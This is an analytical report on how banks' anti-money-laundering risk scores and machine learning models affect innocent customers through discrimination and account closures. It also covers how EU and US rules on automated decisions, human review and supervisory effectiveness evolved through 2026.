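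Cases about machine learning models may still be to come. At U.S. Bank, HSBC, NatWest and UBS, the penalty came three to five and a half years after the monitoring failures ended. If a bank adopted a faulty model in 2022 and corrected it in 2025, a similar delay would put the penalty between 2028 and 2031.

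## Customers scored by machine: account closures, discrimination and the right to an answer

Authorities imposed those penalties because firms missed money laundering or withheld information, and none was for harming an innocent customer. Yet an innocent customer with a high risk score may face repeated questions, delayed payments or a closed account. Some groups are much more likely than others to face these problems.

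### How a nurse scores higher than her neighbor

A customer risk score starts with facts the bank collects when someone opens an account. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), known as the AML Regulation, which applies from 10 July 2027, these include a person's full name, place of birth, nationalities and any refugee status. The European Union also lists factors that banks must consider, such as countries to which the customer has "relevant personal links," businesses that handle a lot of cash, and payments from unknown third parties. The lists are not exhaustive, and the bank decides how much each factor counts, which in a simple system means how many points it adds to the score.

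In this invented example, a nurse and her neighbor have the same job and salary. The nurse's mother lives in a country on a high-risk list. Every month her two brothers send her their share of their mother's rent, and she transfers the total. The bank looks more closely at anyone who scores above 50.

| Fact about the customer | Nurse | Neighbor |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points for everyone | 10 | 10 |
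| Opened the account online | 5 | 5 |
| Born in a listed country | 10 | 0 |
| Sends money to a listed country | 25 | 0 |
| Receives money from people the bank does not know | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 65 | 15 |

Fifty of the nurse's 65 points come from having family abroad, which the bank has in effect counted three times. If it removed place of birth to avoid discriminating, she would still score 55, and her payments would still indicate her origin. Occupation can also indicate origin where one community runs many of a city's cash businesses, and a donation to a mosque reveals a customer's likely religion more directly than a passport does.

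A bank can use a factor that predicts laundering and still treat groups very unequally. Suppose 100,000 of a bank's 1,000,000 customers have close ties to a listed country. In both groups, one customer in 1,000 launders money, and launderers are twice as likely as others in their group to send money to a listed country. The bank flags everyone who sends money to one.

| | Close ties to a listed country | Everyone else |
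|---|---|---|
| Customers | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Launderers | 100 | 900 |
| Customers flagged | 30,000 | 9,000 |
| Launderers among them | 60 | 18 |
| Precision | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Innocent customers flagged | 30% | 1% |

An innocent customer in the first group is 30 times as likely to be questioned as one in the second, but a bank that compared only precision would find no difference between the groups.

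The bank's records would then show 60 launderers per 100,000 customers with ties to a listed country and 2 per 100,000 among everyone else, although both groups launder at the same rate. A model trained on these records would learn to treat such ties as a sign of crime.

### From a high score to a closed account

Under the AML Regulation, banks must update their information on high-risk customers at least once a year, and on other customers at least every five years. A bank that cannot complete its checks must refuse the customer or end the relationship, and consider filing a suspicion report. The nurse could therefore lose her account because her brothers did not send copies of their payslips, even if no one had found evidence of a crime.

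If the bank suspects that a payment involves criminal money, it must hold the payment until it has filed a report. It may then make the payment after three working days unless the financial intelligence unit tells it not to. Even this short delay can make a customer late with the rent.

Banks also have a commercial reason to close accounts. If an annual review costs €100 and the account earns €50 a year, the bank loses money on the customer even if every review clears her. Some banks respond by dropping whole categories of customers, which is called de-risking. The European Banking Authority and AMLA, the new EU supervisor, have until July 2027 to issue guidelines on how banks can follow the AML rules while giving people access to basic accounts.

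A bank can refuse a customer without using a score. Daily Sabah's *Muslims face structural discrimination by Dutch banks, institutions* describes a foundation that wanted an account at Regiobank but received a negative recommendation because religious organizations did not fit the bank's "target group."

### What Dutch investigations found

The Netherlands has examined these harms unusually closely. Its finance ministry commissioned the consultancy KPMG and the polling firm I&O Research to study discrimination by banks and payment companies. One person in ten reported experiencing it, and the share was higher among young people and people with ethnic minority backgrounds, according to Dutch News' *Bank clients do experience discrimination* (2024). The ministry told parliament that excessive checks were the behavior people mentioned most often. The minister called the results unacceptable.

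The study measured how people felt banks treated them, not the treatment itself. People may take a routine question as an insult, or never suspect that a biased model rejected their application. The results are good evidence that the checks damage trust, but they can't show how many accounts banks closed wrongly or whether software was responsible.

The evidence about individual cases is firmer. In July 2024 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whose findings are not legally binding, concluded that ING had discriminated against two clients by carrying out extra checks because of their foreign surnames, according to Dutch News' *ING carried out extra checks on clients with foreign names* (2024). The following year ING apologized for how it questioned customers during AML checks, according to Dutch News' *ING apologises for discriminatory impact of anti-fraud checks* (2025). The two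 cases show that such discrimination occurred but don't establish how common it was.

In March 2026 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined the system of anti-money-laundering checks as a whole. The checks can leave people unable to open or keep an account or send money to relatives abroad, Dutch News (2026) reported. Even relatives of former judges and politicians can have trouble getting a loan. *Anti-money laundering checks* (2026), the court's report, puts banks' compliance costs at about €1.6 billion in 2024, up from €1.16 billion in 2021. The quality of the banks' reports varied, but neither the financial intelligence unit nor DNB checked it, so the authorities could not say what the public was getting in return for the burden on customers.

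DNB studied 25 banks' precautions against discrimination in 2024. Its follow-up survey in 2025 also covered sanctions checks and, for the first time, payment companies (DNB, 2025). DNB could only make recommendations because it does not enforce the ban on discrimination (DNB, *Discriminatie Bewust Tegengaan*, 2025). It can demand that a bank catch more launderers, but it has no equivalent power when the bank's checks fall mainly on one ethnic group.

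The AFM, the markets supervisor, reported some progress in *Combating Discrimination by Banks* (2026). By then, all the firms it studied acknowledged that customers experienced discrimination, although most said this had taken them time.

Counting wrongful closures would require a different kind of study. Researchers could take a random sample of closed accounts, hide the names and scores, and ask independent analysts which customers they would have kept. To measure discrimination against applicants, researchers could send banks pairs of applications that were identical except for the surname.

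### How much the law requires

Banks reply that they are doing what the law demands. Medy van der Laan, who chaired the Dutch Banking Association, accepted that customers with diverse ethnic backgrounds face more checks, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse clients face more checks at Dutch banks*. She blamed the Dutch AML law, which requires banks to investigate transactions with listed countries, and said these customers were more likely to have family there. A spokesperson for the association said that ethnic or religious background was no reason for extra scrutiny. Both statements can be true, because a bank that ignores ethnicity completely can still produce the results in the table above.

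DNB supports part of this reply. Its 2024 report explained that banks must give every customer a risk profile and ask more questions when the risk is higher, for example because of transactions with high-risk countries. The European lists also include countries that FATF, the global standard-setter, has placed under increased monitoring. FATF revises its lists regularly, so the nurse's monthly transfer could become a risk factor without any change in what she does.

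The law only partly explains the nurse's score. Under the AML Regulation, a bank must analyze each customer's risk individually, and the listed factors only indicate "potentially higher risk." The bank also decides how many points each factor adds. Nothing requires it to count the nurse's family three times, or to keep counting the transfers after she has explained them. Once the bank knows about her mother, it should expect a regular payment toward the rent.

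Checks based on surnames are harder to defend. A bank must compare names with sanctions lists, but the finding against ING shows that this duty does not justify every check triggered by a name.

### Why the bank may not give its reasons

When a bank closes a customer's account, she will want to know why. Part of the reason may be that the bank has reported her, which it is not allowed to reveal. This secrecy prevents suspects from moving money or destroying evidence, and protects the staff who file reports.

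US banks often took the confidentiality of suspicious activity reports to mean that they should tell customers nothing. In September 2026, FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers*, issued with four other agencies, clarified that confidentiality covers the report and anything that would reveal its existence, but not the facts behind it. A bank may discuss the dates, amounts and parties of suspicious transactions, ask where money came from, and tell a customer that a closure may be related to suspected fraud. It may do so even if an informed person could guess from these facts that a report exists.

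A US bank could therefore tell the nurse that it was closing her account because of transfers from two people it could not identify, and she could reply that they are her brothers. A launderer would receive the same letter, but he already knows what payments he made and can infer from the closure that the bank has noticed something. Disclosing these facts is riskier while the account is open and the police are watching it.

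The agencies did not change the law, so the bank may explain but does not have to. But Morrison Foerster reads the statement as a sign that regulators want banks to be more forthcoming.

The agencies also cited Executive Order 14331, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, which President Trump issued in August 2025. The order concerns "debanking," a term for banks denying people accounts, often used when the suspected reason is political. The administration would pursue past debanking on political or religious grounds, according to American Banker's *OCC warns banks against violating financial privacy*.

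Under rules that followed in 2026, three of the regulators (the OCC, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the National Credit Union Administration) may not push a bank to drop customers because of their political, social, cultural or religious views. They also may not do so solely because a customer's lawful business is politically disfavored and seems bad for the bank's reputation. These rules would help a gun dealer whose bank had come under pressure from an examiner, but they would do much less for the nurse, because her problem is that her payments resemble laundering.

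The OCC also told banks to file voluntary suspicious activity reports, which the law does not require, only when they identify "concrete suspicious activity." This should reduce one kind of defensive reporting and could spare some customers a report based on little more than a high score.

European secrecy rules are broader than those in the US. Under the AML Regulation, a bank may not tell a customer that it has filed a report, that it has assessed her transactions for suspicion, or that it may be carrying out a money-laundering analysis. US regulators allow a bank's letter to mention "suspicious activity," but in Europe such a letter could break this rule. A European bank can more safely say that the customer did not document the source of €4,000.

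A bank can also reveal that it has filed a report of suspicious activity by saying nothing. If it explained every account closure except those connected with a report, customers who received no explanation would know they had been reported. The bank needs an explanation it can truthfully give in both cases, such as a list of the facts it could not verify.

### European limits on automated decisions

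Three European laws apply to a bank that lets software judge its customers:

| Law | What it covers | What the customer gets | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Decisions based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly serious effects | Protection from such decisions, with exceptions that require safeguards | May 2018 |
| AML Regulation, Article 76(5) | Decisions that result from automated processes or AI | Human intervention in the main decisions, an explanation and a chance to challenge, except in relation to a suspicion report | 10 July 2027 |
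| AI Act | High-risk AI systems, a category that generally leaves out banks' AML software | Usually no additional right to an explanation | 2 December 2027 for the relevant high-risk duties |

The GDPR allows a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorizes it with suitable safeguards. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for banks to avoid these rules by having an employee approve each decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

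The ruling concerned a creditworthiness score from another company. It applies most naturally to AML when a bank buys risk scores from a vendor or receives them from a group of banks. When a bank scores its own customers, a court would still have to determine whether the employee made a real decision.

Similarly, under the AML Regulation, banks that exchange information about suspicious customers may not refuse or drop a customer because of another bank's information without making their own assessment. This will matter in the Netherlands, where the finance minister wants to look again at a shared monitoring system. A mistaken score in such a system could affect a customer at more than one bank. A bank also may not outsource the decision on a customer's risk profile, except in a special case for investment funds.

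Article 76(5) is more specific. *Harnessing AI for AML/CFT* (Roussos and Hajduk, 2025) describes it as the first legal provision devoted to banks' use of AI against money laundering. It allows a bank to use automated processes for decisions about customers on three conditions. First, the system may use only data the bank obtained for its customer checks. This would rule out a purchased marketing profile but not nationality, which banks must collect. Second, there must be "meaningful human intervention" in any decision to accept, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, or to increase or reduce the checks on a customer. Third, the customer must be able to obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a suspicion report.

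The second condition covers more than account closures. If a model moves 20,000 customers into the high-risk group and the bank then checks them more closely, a person has to intervene meaningfully in each decision. The same applies to customers the model moves into a lower-risk group. That safeguard might have helped NatWest when a bulk process rated its largest launderer low-risk. But the text does not mention holding up a payment from an existing account, which can hurt a customer as much as refusing a one-off transaction.

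The exception for suspicion reports plainly bars the nurse from demanding a copy of a report about her. It is less clear whether it also bars her from demanding reasons for an account closure that followed from the same suspicion. A narrow reading would preserve her right to challenge the closure, but the bank would have to explain its decision without mentioning the assessment behind it.

The AI Act fills few of these gaps. Its list of high-risk systems includes software that judges people's creditworthiness but exempts software for detecting financial fraud. The list does not mention banks' AML systems, and a laundering score does not measure creditworthiness, so the score should normally fall outside the list. A bank that also used the score to decide on loans would find that harder to argue. Since February 2025 the Act has also banned AI that relies solely on profiling or personality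 traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. A score built only from age, nationality and occupation would come closer to this ban than one that starts from particular suspicious payments.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for systems on this list from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also lets firms exceptionally process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias in AI systems outside the high-risk category too. Firms must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data afterward. A bank could use this data to find out whether it flags, for example, 30% of innocent customers in one group and 1% in another, but the provision does not require it to check.

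*Combatting financial crime with AI* (Brewczyńska, 2026) suggests that the lawmakers who wrote the EU's AI and anti-money-laundering rules coordinated little. It finds inconsistencies in how the two sets of rules define AI systems, assess risks and describe human oversight. The published AML Regulation even cites the AI Act as "Regulation (EU) 2024/xxx" because the Act did not yet have a number.

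### Whether monitoring everyone violates fundamental rights

*Do AI-based anti-money laundering (AML) systems violate European fundamental rights?* (Bertrand, Maxwell and Vamparys, 2021) argues that the problem extends beyond any one model. European law allows the state to intrude on people's privacy only if a clear law provides for it and the intrusion is necessary and proportionate. The paper identifies five weaknesses. AML laws are too vague about what banks must do, and nobody can measure whether monitoring works. Monitoring covers everything from terrorism to tax fraud, although European case law reserves intrusive monitoring for the most serious crimes. The people it targets never find out, and no institution considers effectiveness and fundamental rights together.

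*Current anti-money laundering (AML) techniques violate fundamental rights*, an earlier version of the argument from Télécom Paris, also objects to analyzing every customer's transactions. It relies on two judgments, *Digital Rights Ireland* and *Tele2 Sverige*, in which the Court of Justice limited governments' power to make phone companies keep everyone's data for the police. The three researchers thought AI made most of the existing problems worse and added one, the difficulty of explaining its results. In *Netherlands Welfare Case Sheds Light on Explainable AI for AML-CFT*, Maxwell and Vamparys compare AI in AML to a Dutch welfare-fraud system that a court in The Hague found was not transparent enough.

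Banks can answer the comparison with phone data by saying that they need payment records to run accounts and that most of their analysis never leaves the bank. That answer is incomplete, because the state requires the analysis and is told of any suspicions it raises. EDRi's *Outsourcing crime control* (2026), by the campaign group Privacy First, objects to this transfer of police work to private companies.

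The EU has since dealt with part of the first complaint. The AML Regulation sets out what data banks must collect and when they may automate decisions, and AMLA will publish indicators of suspicious behavior. However, more detailed rules leave banks less freedom to choose their methods. The researchers wanted the law to prescribe specific monitoring practices, with sensitive parts kept confidential, but bunq could replace questionnaires with data analysis only because Dutch law left the method open.

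Their second complaint is the most persuasive, because it is hard to show that monitoring is necessary when nobody knows how many launderers it catches. The Dutch audit shows that this was still unknown in 2026. They go too far, though, in inferring that uninvestigated reports serve no purpose, since investigators also search old reports for people they already suspect. They propose regular feedback from the authorities, which EU law will soon require in a limited form.

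They also propose light checks on everyone and intrusive profiling only for the riskiest customers. That would protect most people's privacy, but it would make the risk score even more important. In the example above, the intrusive profiling would fall mostly on people with family in listed countries.

Their proposal to tell people about a report once doing so can no longer harm an investigation suits the problem better. It would let the nurse correct a mistake, though possibly years late. With millions of reports, authorities would probably need a default date for disclosure and a simple way to postpone it.

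Roussos and Hajduk argue that banks cannot justify training models on customers' data as a legal obligation, because no law requires banks to use AI. They think banks could instead rely on a "legitimate interest" if that interest passes a strict test weighing it against the customers' interests. Customers would then have a right to object, which launderers could also use.

### When human review is worth having

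European lawmakers rely heavily on human intervention but do not define what makes it meaningful. Meaningful intervention is difficult because most AML alerts flag innocent customers. In the opening example, a bank flags 800 launderers and 19,980 innocent customers. Suppose a careful reviewer recognizes 80% of the launderers and clears 95% of the innocent customers. If the bank closes the accounts of everyone the reviewer does not clear, 640 launderers and 999 innocent customers would lose their accounts.

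| | Launderers' accounts closed | Innocent customers' accounts closed | Share of closures that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 640 | 999 | 61% |
| Two reviewers who judge independently and must agree | 512 | 50 | 9% |
| Second reviewer copies the first | 640 | 999 | 61% |

Even with this careful reviewer, most of the bank's account closures would be wrongful. A second opinion would prevent 949 wrongful closures and require only 1,639 more reviews, but 128 more launderers would keep their accounts. The bank could still monitor those accounts and report suspicions about them.

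The benefit disappears if the second reviewer has no new information, because two people who read the same file with the same score tend to make the same mistakes. The customer is the best source of new information, so letting customers answer before their accounts are closed improves accuracy as well as fairness. The nurse can show that the unknown senders are her brothers. A launderer can forge documents, but the bank can check them, and a forged document is better evidence of laundering than a high score.

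Review also takes time. At five minutes per customer, one full-time employee could approve all 20,780 decisions in a year, and the bank could say that a human had been involved in each. At 30 minutes, it would need about six people. However, the big Dutch banks said in October 2025 that they expected to cut about 2,600 AML jobs, according to Dutch News, equal to a fifth of the 13,000 full-time positions that eight banks devoted to this work in 2024.

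Reviewers also need to be free to disagree with the software. As with defensive reporting, they have more to fear from keeping a launderer than from dropping an innocent customer. Banks could correct this imbalance by counting wrongful closures in the same performance reports as missed launderers.

The rate at which reviewers overrule the software is a poor measure unless the bank also considers how often the software is wrong. When only 4% of flags are correct, reviewers should disagree with most of them. Reviewers who agreed with half of the 20,780 flags would be wrong about at least 9,590 customers.

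A more direct test is to change the score and leave the rest of the file alone. The bank could copy the files of 200 old cases that reviewers had cleared, raise the scores in half the copies, and give each half to a different group of reviewers. If reviewers cleared 95 of the 100 cases with original scores but only 70 of the 100 with raised scores, the score would be influencing decisions far more than the facts justified. The bank would have good reason to doubt that its reviewers' intervention was meaningful, and a customer's lawyer could argue, by analogy with SCHUFA, that the software had made the decision.

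## From checking process to testing results, 2020 to 2026

Changing the scores in copies of old files tests what a bank's reviewers do, but US examiners have more often checked whether a bank wrote the right procedures and kept the right records. Since 2020, Congress, the Treasury and the banks have said that supervision should focus more on results. The rules produced so far include little about how to measure results.

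### Three attempts to define an effective program

In September 2020, FinCEN asked for comments on a three-part definition of an effective AML program. A bank would have to identify and reduce its risks, comply with its reporting duties, and provide information "with a high degree of usefulness to government authorities." The third requirement concerned results, so a bank could follow every procedure and still not meet it.

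Congress then passed the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021. It required the Treasury to publish national priorities and to consider that banks spend private money on AML partly for the public's benefit. Under the act, banks should also direct more attention to higher-risk customers and activities "rather than toward lower-risk customers and activities." A bank could read that as permission to spend less time on customers such as salaried teachers and more on customers such as importers.

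In July 2024, FinCEN proposed a rule to implement the law but changed this wording. Its version only required banks to consider which customers were higher-risk and which were lower-risk when allocating resources. Commenters objected that examiners could still penalize a bank for moving staff away from low-risk customers, and none supported the new wording. They also expected the proposed risk assessment to become a box-checking exercise on top of the assessments banks already did.

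FinCEN withdrew that proposal in April 2026 and published another, which returns to the wording Congress chose. FinCEN quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's complaint that supervisors too often had a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation." Yet under the new proposal, a program would be effective if the bank had established it properly and was implementing it "in all material respects." The definition leaves out whether the program is useful to the government.

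The OCC, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the National Credit Union Administration made matching proposals in April, and the Federal Reserve followed on July 7. In late October, Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly (2026 Q3)* (2026) still described the agencies' rules as proposed. FinCEN plans to give banks 12 months after it issues the final rule, so the new standard is very unlikely to apply before late 2027.

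On November 17, FinCEN added to the package by proposing new rules on customer due diligence. The FDIC (2026) welcomed the proposal, and its chairman, Travis Hill, said banks would be more effective if they had more flexibility to focus on the greatest threats.

### Designing a program and carrying it out

Under the April proposal, a bank establishes a program by designing it. The design must include risk-based procedures, independent testing, staff training and a compliance officer located in the United States. The bank maintains the program by implementing that design.

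The distinction determines when supervisors may act. The proposal does not restrict them if a bank has not established a proper program. If it has, FinCEN and the banking agencies could take major action over the program only for a "significant or systemic" failure to implement it, not for isolated, technical or immaterial failures.

FinCEN lists three kinds of failure that might be serious enough to meet the higher bar. A bank might stop carrying out its procedures consistently because it lacks the resources, for example by repeatedly ignoring warnings. Its monitoring software might miss a material volume of transactions. Or its data might be so poor that the bank cannot manage its risks. These examples resemble the failures at U.S. Bank, TD Bank and HSBC, so the higher bar would probably not have protected any bank that behaved as they did.

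FinCEN has not applied the new test to old cases, but its explanations suggest how it might treat failures like those in the earlier sections:

| Failure | Likely treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| A bank starts offering phone payments and never adapts its monitoring to them | Failure to establish, so the higher bar does not apply |
| Software leaves most of a bank's transaction volume unexamined | Failure to implement, probably serious enough for action |
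| Analysts mishandle the alerts on four customers | Failure to implement, possibly too isolated for action |
| A securities broker's software misses foreign wires | The higher bar does not apply, because it covers only banks |

The first row shows how much may depend on whether a failure is classified as one of design or implementation. A bank that adds a product or enters a new region must update its risk assessment and, where appropriate, redesign its controls. If it doesn't, its program may no longer count as established, even if it did when written. Supervisors will therefore have a reason to call a failure a design fault, and the bank's lawyers to call it a lapse in implementation.

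A learned model can become less effective even when a bank follows its procedures exactly. Suppose launderers move from cash to instant transfers and the model's recall drops from 80% to 50%. The bank's procedures no longer fit its risks, and it must update its risk assessment promptly after any significant change that it "knows or has reason to know" about. A bank that never tests its model may not know about the change, so a supervisor would have to show that it had reason to. Regular tests would show whether the bank knew, but they would also give the supervisor evidence against it.

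The third row involves a problem of proof. If an examiner reads 30 randomly chosen files and finds that analysts mishandled three, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 2% to 27%. A rate of 2% might be isolated, while 27% is surely systemic. With 30 bad files out of 300, the range narrows to between 7% and 14%, but the examiner has to read ten times as many files. Unless US agencies give their examiners more time or better ways to sample, the higher bar will in practice protect some banks whose failures are widespread.

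The proposal does not change criminal liability. It also does not bind state supervisors, so New York could still enforce its own rule on transaction monitoring.

### FinCEN's review of other supervisors

FinCEN has overall authority over the Bank Secrecy Act, but the examiners who visit banks work for other agencies. Under the proposal, an agency using authority delegated by FinCEN would have to notify FinCEN in writing at least 30 days before taking a significant supervisory action, and send it the relevant parts of the draft and the working papers behind it. FinCEN could comment on how effective the bank's program was, and the agency would have to consider the comments but would not have to follow them. An agency could shorten the 30 days on its own judgment if a bank's practices were unsafe or unsound.

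The review could correct a weakness in examinations. In 2018, Greg Baer told senators that examiners grade alerts and reports because they do not know about a bank's successes with law enforcement. FinCEN runs the database in which investigators search for reports, so it can more easily find out whether anyone used them. If an examiner wanted to criticize a bank for closing too many alerts, FinCEN might be able to add that the bank's reports had helped with several trafficking cases.

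But a bank's successful reports can't show how many launderers it missed. TD Bank could have supplied excellent reports on some customers while leaving most of its transaction volume unmonitored. FinCEN's comments would therefore be most useful for judging the quality of reports, and should carry less weight when an examiner criticizes how much activity the bank monitors.

The review could also become slow. A "significant" action includes any written communication in which a regulator identifies a deficiency and expects the bank to take significant or programmatic steps to fix it. That definition could cover many examination findings that never lead to a fine. FinCEN asks whether "any written communication" is too broad, and whether to limit the review to banks with at least $10 billion in assets. Such a limit would focus FinCEN's staff on the banks where a monitoring failure affects the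 most money.

### The promise about new technology

FinCEN says that banks that experiment responsibly with new technology will not face additional risk of a major action "solely based on the use of innovative technologies." This goes further than the agencies' 2018 statement on pilot projects, in which they said only that a pilot that exposed gaps would not necessarily lead to supervisory action.

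The word "solely" limits the promise. If a bank replaced its cash rules with a learned model that missed structured deposits, FinCEN could still act over the missed deposits. The word "responsibly", which FinCEN does not define, also limits the promise. For a bank that wants software to close 12,468 alerts without review, a sensible minimum would be to have analysts review a random sample and record what they find.

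The promise also does not cover examiners' observations, suggestions and informal comments, which the proposal excludes from its definition of a significant supervisory action. It does cover any FinCEN enforcement action, formal or informal, and written findings that call for significant changes at a bank. Some of the pressure banks described in 2021 may have come from examiners' informal comments, for example when an examiner expected a bank to run two systems side by side for a year. An examiner could still discourage a new model that way without breaking the promise.

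FinCEN would give banks some credit for using AI. When deciding whether to take action against a bank, or reviewing another agency's plan to do so, its director would consider, among other factors, whether the bank had used innovative methods with "demonstrable outputs." FinCEN's examples include effective use of AI and federated learning, in which several banks train a shared model without pooling their customers' data.

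Much will depend on which outputs FinCEN counts. A bank can easily show that a new model cut its alerts by 60%, but that doesn't show whether the model catches more launderers. If FinCEN accepted that figure, a bank could earn credit for reducing its workload. Comparing the old and new systems on invented laundering cases that were not used to develop either one would provide better evidence. FinCEN has asked for comments on how its director should judge these outputs.

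### The model guidance of April 2026

A week after FinCEN's proposal appeared in the Federal Register, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC issued new guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's letter, SR 26-2, replaced the 2011 general guidance and the 2021 statement on AML systems.

The new guidance leaves out many of the systems banks had complained about having to validate. It now defines a model as a "complex" quantitative method and excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind "their design or use." The bank with about 60 monitoring rules could probably remove most of them from its list of models. But some rules may still count as models. A bank that set its $30,000 cash threshold by sampling cases above and below it has arguably used statistics in the rule's design.

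The rule-based systems that the guidance excludes are also the ones that failed most often in the published penalty cases. TD Bank's Zelle threshold and U.S. Bank's alert caps were simple enough for anyone to read. The law still requires banks to test their AML programs independently, so rules have not escaped scrutiny. But a bank should not assume a rule is safe just because the guidance no longer calls it a model, or keep a poor rule just because a better learned model would need more validation.

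The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though smaller banks may need it if they rely heavily on complex models. FinCEN's proposal has no such threshold, so a $5 billion bank that uses a vendor's monitoring model would still have to show that its AML program was reasonably designed.

The Federal Reserve says that failure to comply with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism." According to a footnote, supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor model management. An examiner could therefore no longer criticize a bank just for organizing validation differently from the guidance, but could object if the bank's model had stopped receiving deposit data from one branch and the bank's legally required testing had not detected the gap.

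This should reduce a problem some banks reported in 2021, that examiners applied the old guidance "to the letter." It also gives a bank's own validators less leverage. Before, a validator who wanted money for a proper review could warn managers that an examiner would ask for one. Now the validator has to persuade them that the review is worth the cost or that the law requires it.

The guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences." This definition alone fits AML poorly, because most of the harm from undetected laundering falls on people outside the bank. But the agencies also say that models used to meet regulatory requirements generally carry greater risk, and that a model's importance depends partly on its purpose. A bank should therefore treat its main monitoring model as important even if an error would cost it little.

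Banks also gained some flexibility over timing. When the need is urgent, they may use a model before validation is complete, provided they explain its limits to the people concerned and add controls. A bank facing a new kind of fraud could switch on a detection model within days and have analysts check everything it flags. Using a model to close alerts is rarely as urgent, so banks should normally finish validating such a model first.

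The new guidance omits the special treatment of AML from 2021, when the agencies acknowledged that banks lack information about outcomes and often prioritize coverage. It says only that outcomes analysis depends on a model's objectives and the available data. That is flexible enough for AML, but banks no longer have the one document that explained why a monitoring model needs different tests from a credit model.

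FinCEN, which was never a party to the earlier guidance, has doubts about applying this kind of guidance to AML. In its April proposal, issued before the new version came out, it said it shared certain concerns from the 2021 comments that the approach may be "overly burdensome and ill-fitted to address illicit finance risks." It promised to work with the other agencies on the problem.

FinCEN is right that comparing predictions with outcomes works poorly when nobody knows the outcomes. Other parts of the model guidance fit AML well, including checks on data and independent criticism of a model's design. NatWest's software recorded cash as checks for years, and UBS's new system never received many of the bank's wire transfers. An exemption from all model guidance would remove advice that addresses these faults. A short AML supplement with examples of tests that do not require a bank to know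 who is guilty would be more useful.

### Hong Kong, Singapore and the European Union

While US authorities mostly tried to remove reasons for banks to avoid machine learning, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority pushed banks toward it. In a September 2024 circular, *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Monitoring of Suspicious Activities*, it asked banks to study whether AI could improve their transaction monitoring and to draw up a plan based on the results by the end of March 2025.

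A bank could still conclude that AI did not suit it, but it would have to explain why. Compliance officers are usually more likely to have to defend a new system than an old one, and this requirement partly reverses that incentive. A supervisor's enthusiasm could also lead banks to buy software just to have something to report. A feasibility study is worth reading only if the bank has run the candidate system on its own past transactions and counted the known cases the system would have missed.

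In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed a more cautious approach in its guidelines on AI risk management, which cover financial institutions' use of AI generally, not only in AML. An institution would keep an inventory of its AI systems and rate the importance of each, based on its impact, its complexity and how far the institution relies on it. It would then apply stricter controls to the more important systems.

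Reliance is a useful addition for AML. A model that closes alerts on its own may have the same code as one that sorts alerts for analysts, but it can hide a launderer from everyone at the bank. Under Singapore's approach, the bank would give it a higher risk rating for that reason. Inventories and ratings still check process, however, and a bank could complete them perfectly without learning how many launderers its model misses.

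The European Union is concentrating on making supervision consistent across countries. AMLA is developing a common method for rating the risk in a bank's business and the risk that remains after its controls. If AMLA rates controls mainly from what banks report about themselves, its ratings will be easier to compare across countries than those of national supervisors were, but they will reflect the banks' paperwork rather than how well the controls work.

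AMLA will also be unusually well placed to compare results, because it could run the same hidden set of simulated launderers at all 40 institutions it will supervise directly from 2028. With 200 cases per bank, it could reliably distinguish a bank that caught 75% of them from one that caught 60%, though not from one that caught 70%. The results would be most useful for identifying banks that performed far worse than others with similar customers.

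### Whether supervision will improve or weaken

Haque (2026) writes in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* that banks want better AML data to accompany the US reform. Haque also describes a debate over whether supervision will become smarter or weaker.

Supporters of testing results have good evidence that examiners who checked process rewarded banks for paperwork, including repeat reviews and written explanations that banks produced for years although no law required them. Preparing these records for examiners leaves compliance officers less time to look for launderers.

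The penalty cases complicate this argument. Validators and auditors at TD Bank, and staff who tested alert thresholds at U.S. Bank, had found serious weaknesses years before the penalties. Their reviews were also process checks, and they worked until managers ignored or canceled them. Supervisors should therefore distinguish records that show only that someone followed a procedure from tests that could reveal a missed case. The April proposal protects such tests to some extent, because it treats ignored test results as a sign that a bank is not implementing its program.

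Critics can point out that the proposal still defines "effective" in terms of design and implementation. Suppose two banks each have 1,000 launderers among their customers, and one flags 800 of them while the other flags 400. Both programs would be effective if the banks designed reasonable procedures and followed them. A supervisor could argue that the second bank's design was unreasonable, but only after finding out how many launderers it missed.

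FinCEN warns that it will not accept "paper programs" that meet the rule's technical requirements without detecting more crime. Its example is a bank whose own testing shows that a new type of customer is high-risk but that keeps treating those customers as low-risk. This approach would catch a bank that ignores its own findings, but it would be less effective against one that knows very little about customer risk.

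In 2020 FinCEN had considered making usefulness to law enforcement part of the definition. A good reason not to was that a bank that files few reports can't reliably tell whether they have become more useful. Suppose a bank files 500 reports a year and investigators follow up on 4% of them, the median in the 2017 survey of large banks. It can expect 20 follow-ups, but chance alone could easily produce anything from 12 to 29. If its reports improved and investigators followed up on 5%, the expected number would rise only to 25, well within that range. The bank would need about 6,700 reports in each of two years to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The largest banks file that many, but most do not.

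Banks could also manipulate such a measure. If this bank stopped filing the weaker half of its reports, it might lose four of its 20 follow-ups. Its rate would rise from 4% to 6.4%, even though investigators would have four fewer useful reports.

The April proposal uses results more sparingly, by letting FinCEN's director consider the useful information a bank has provided when deciding whether to act. That limits the damage from a bad measure. It also means that a bank doesn't break the rule just because its reports never help anyone.

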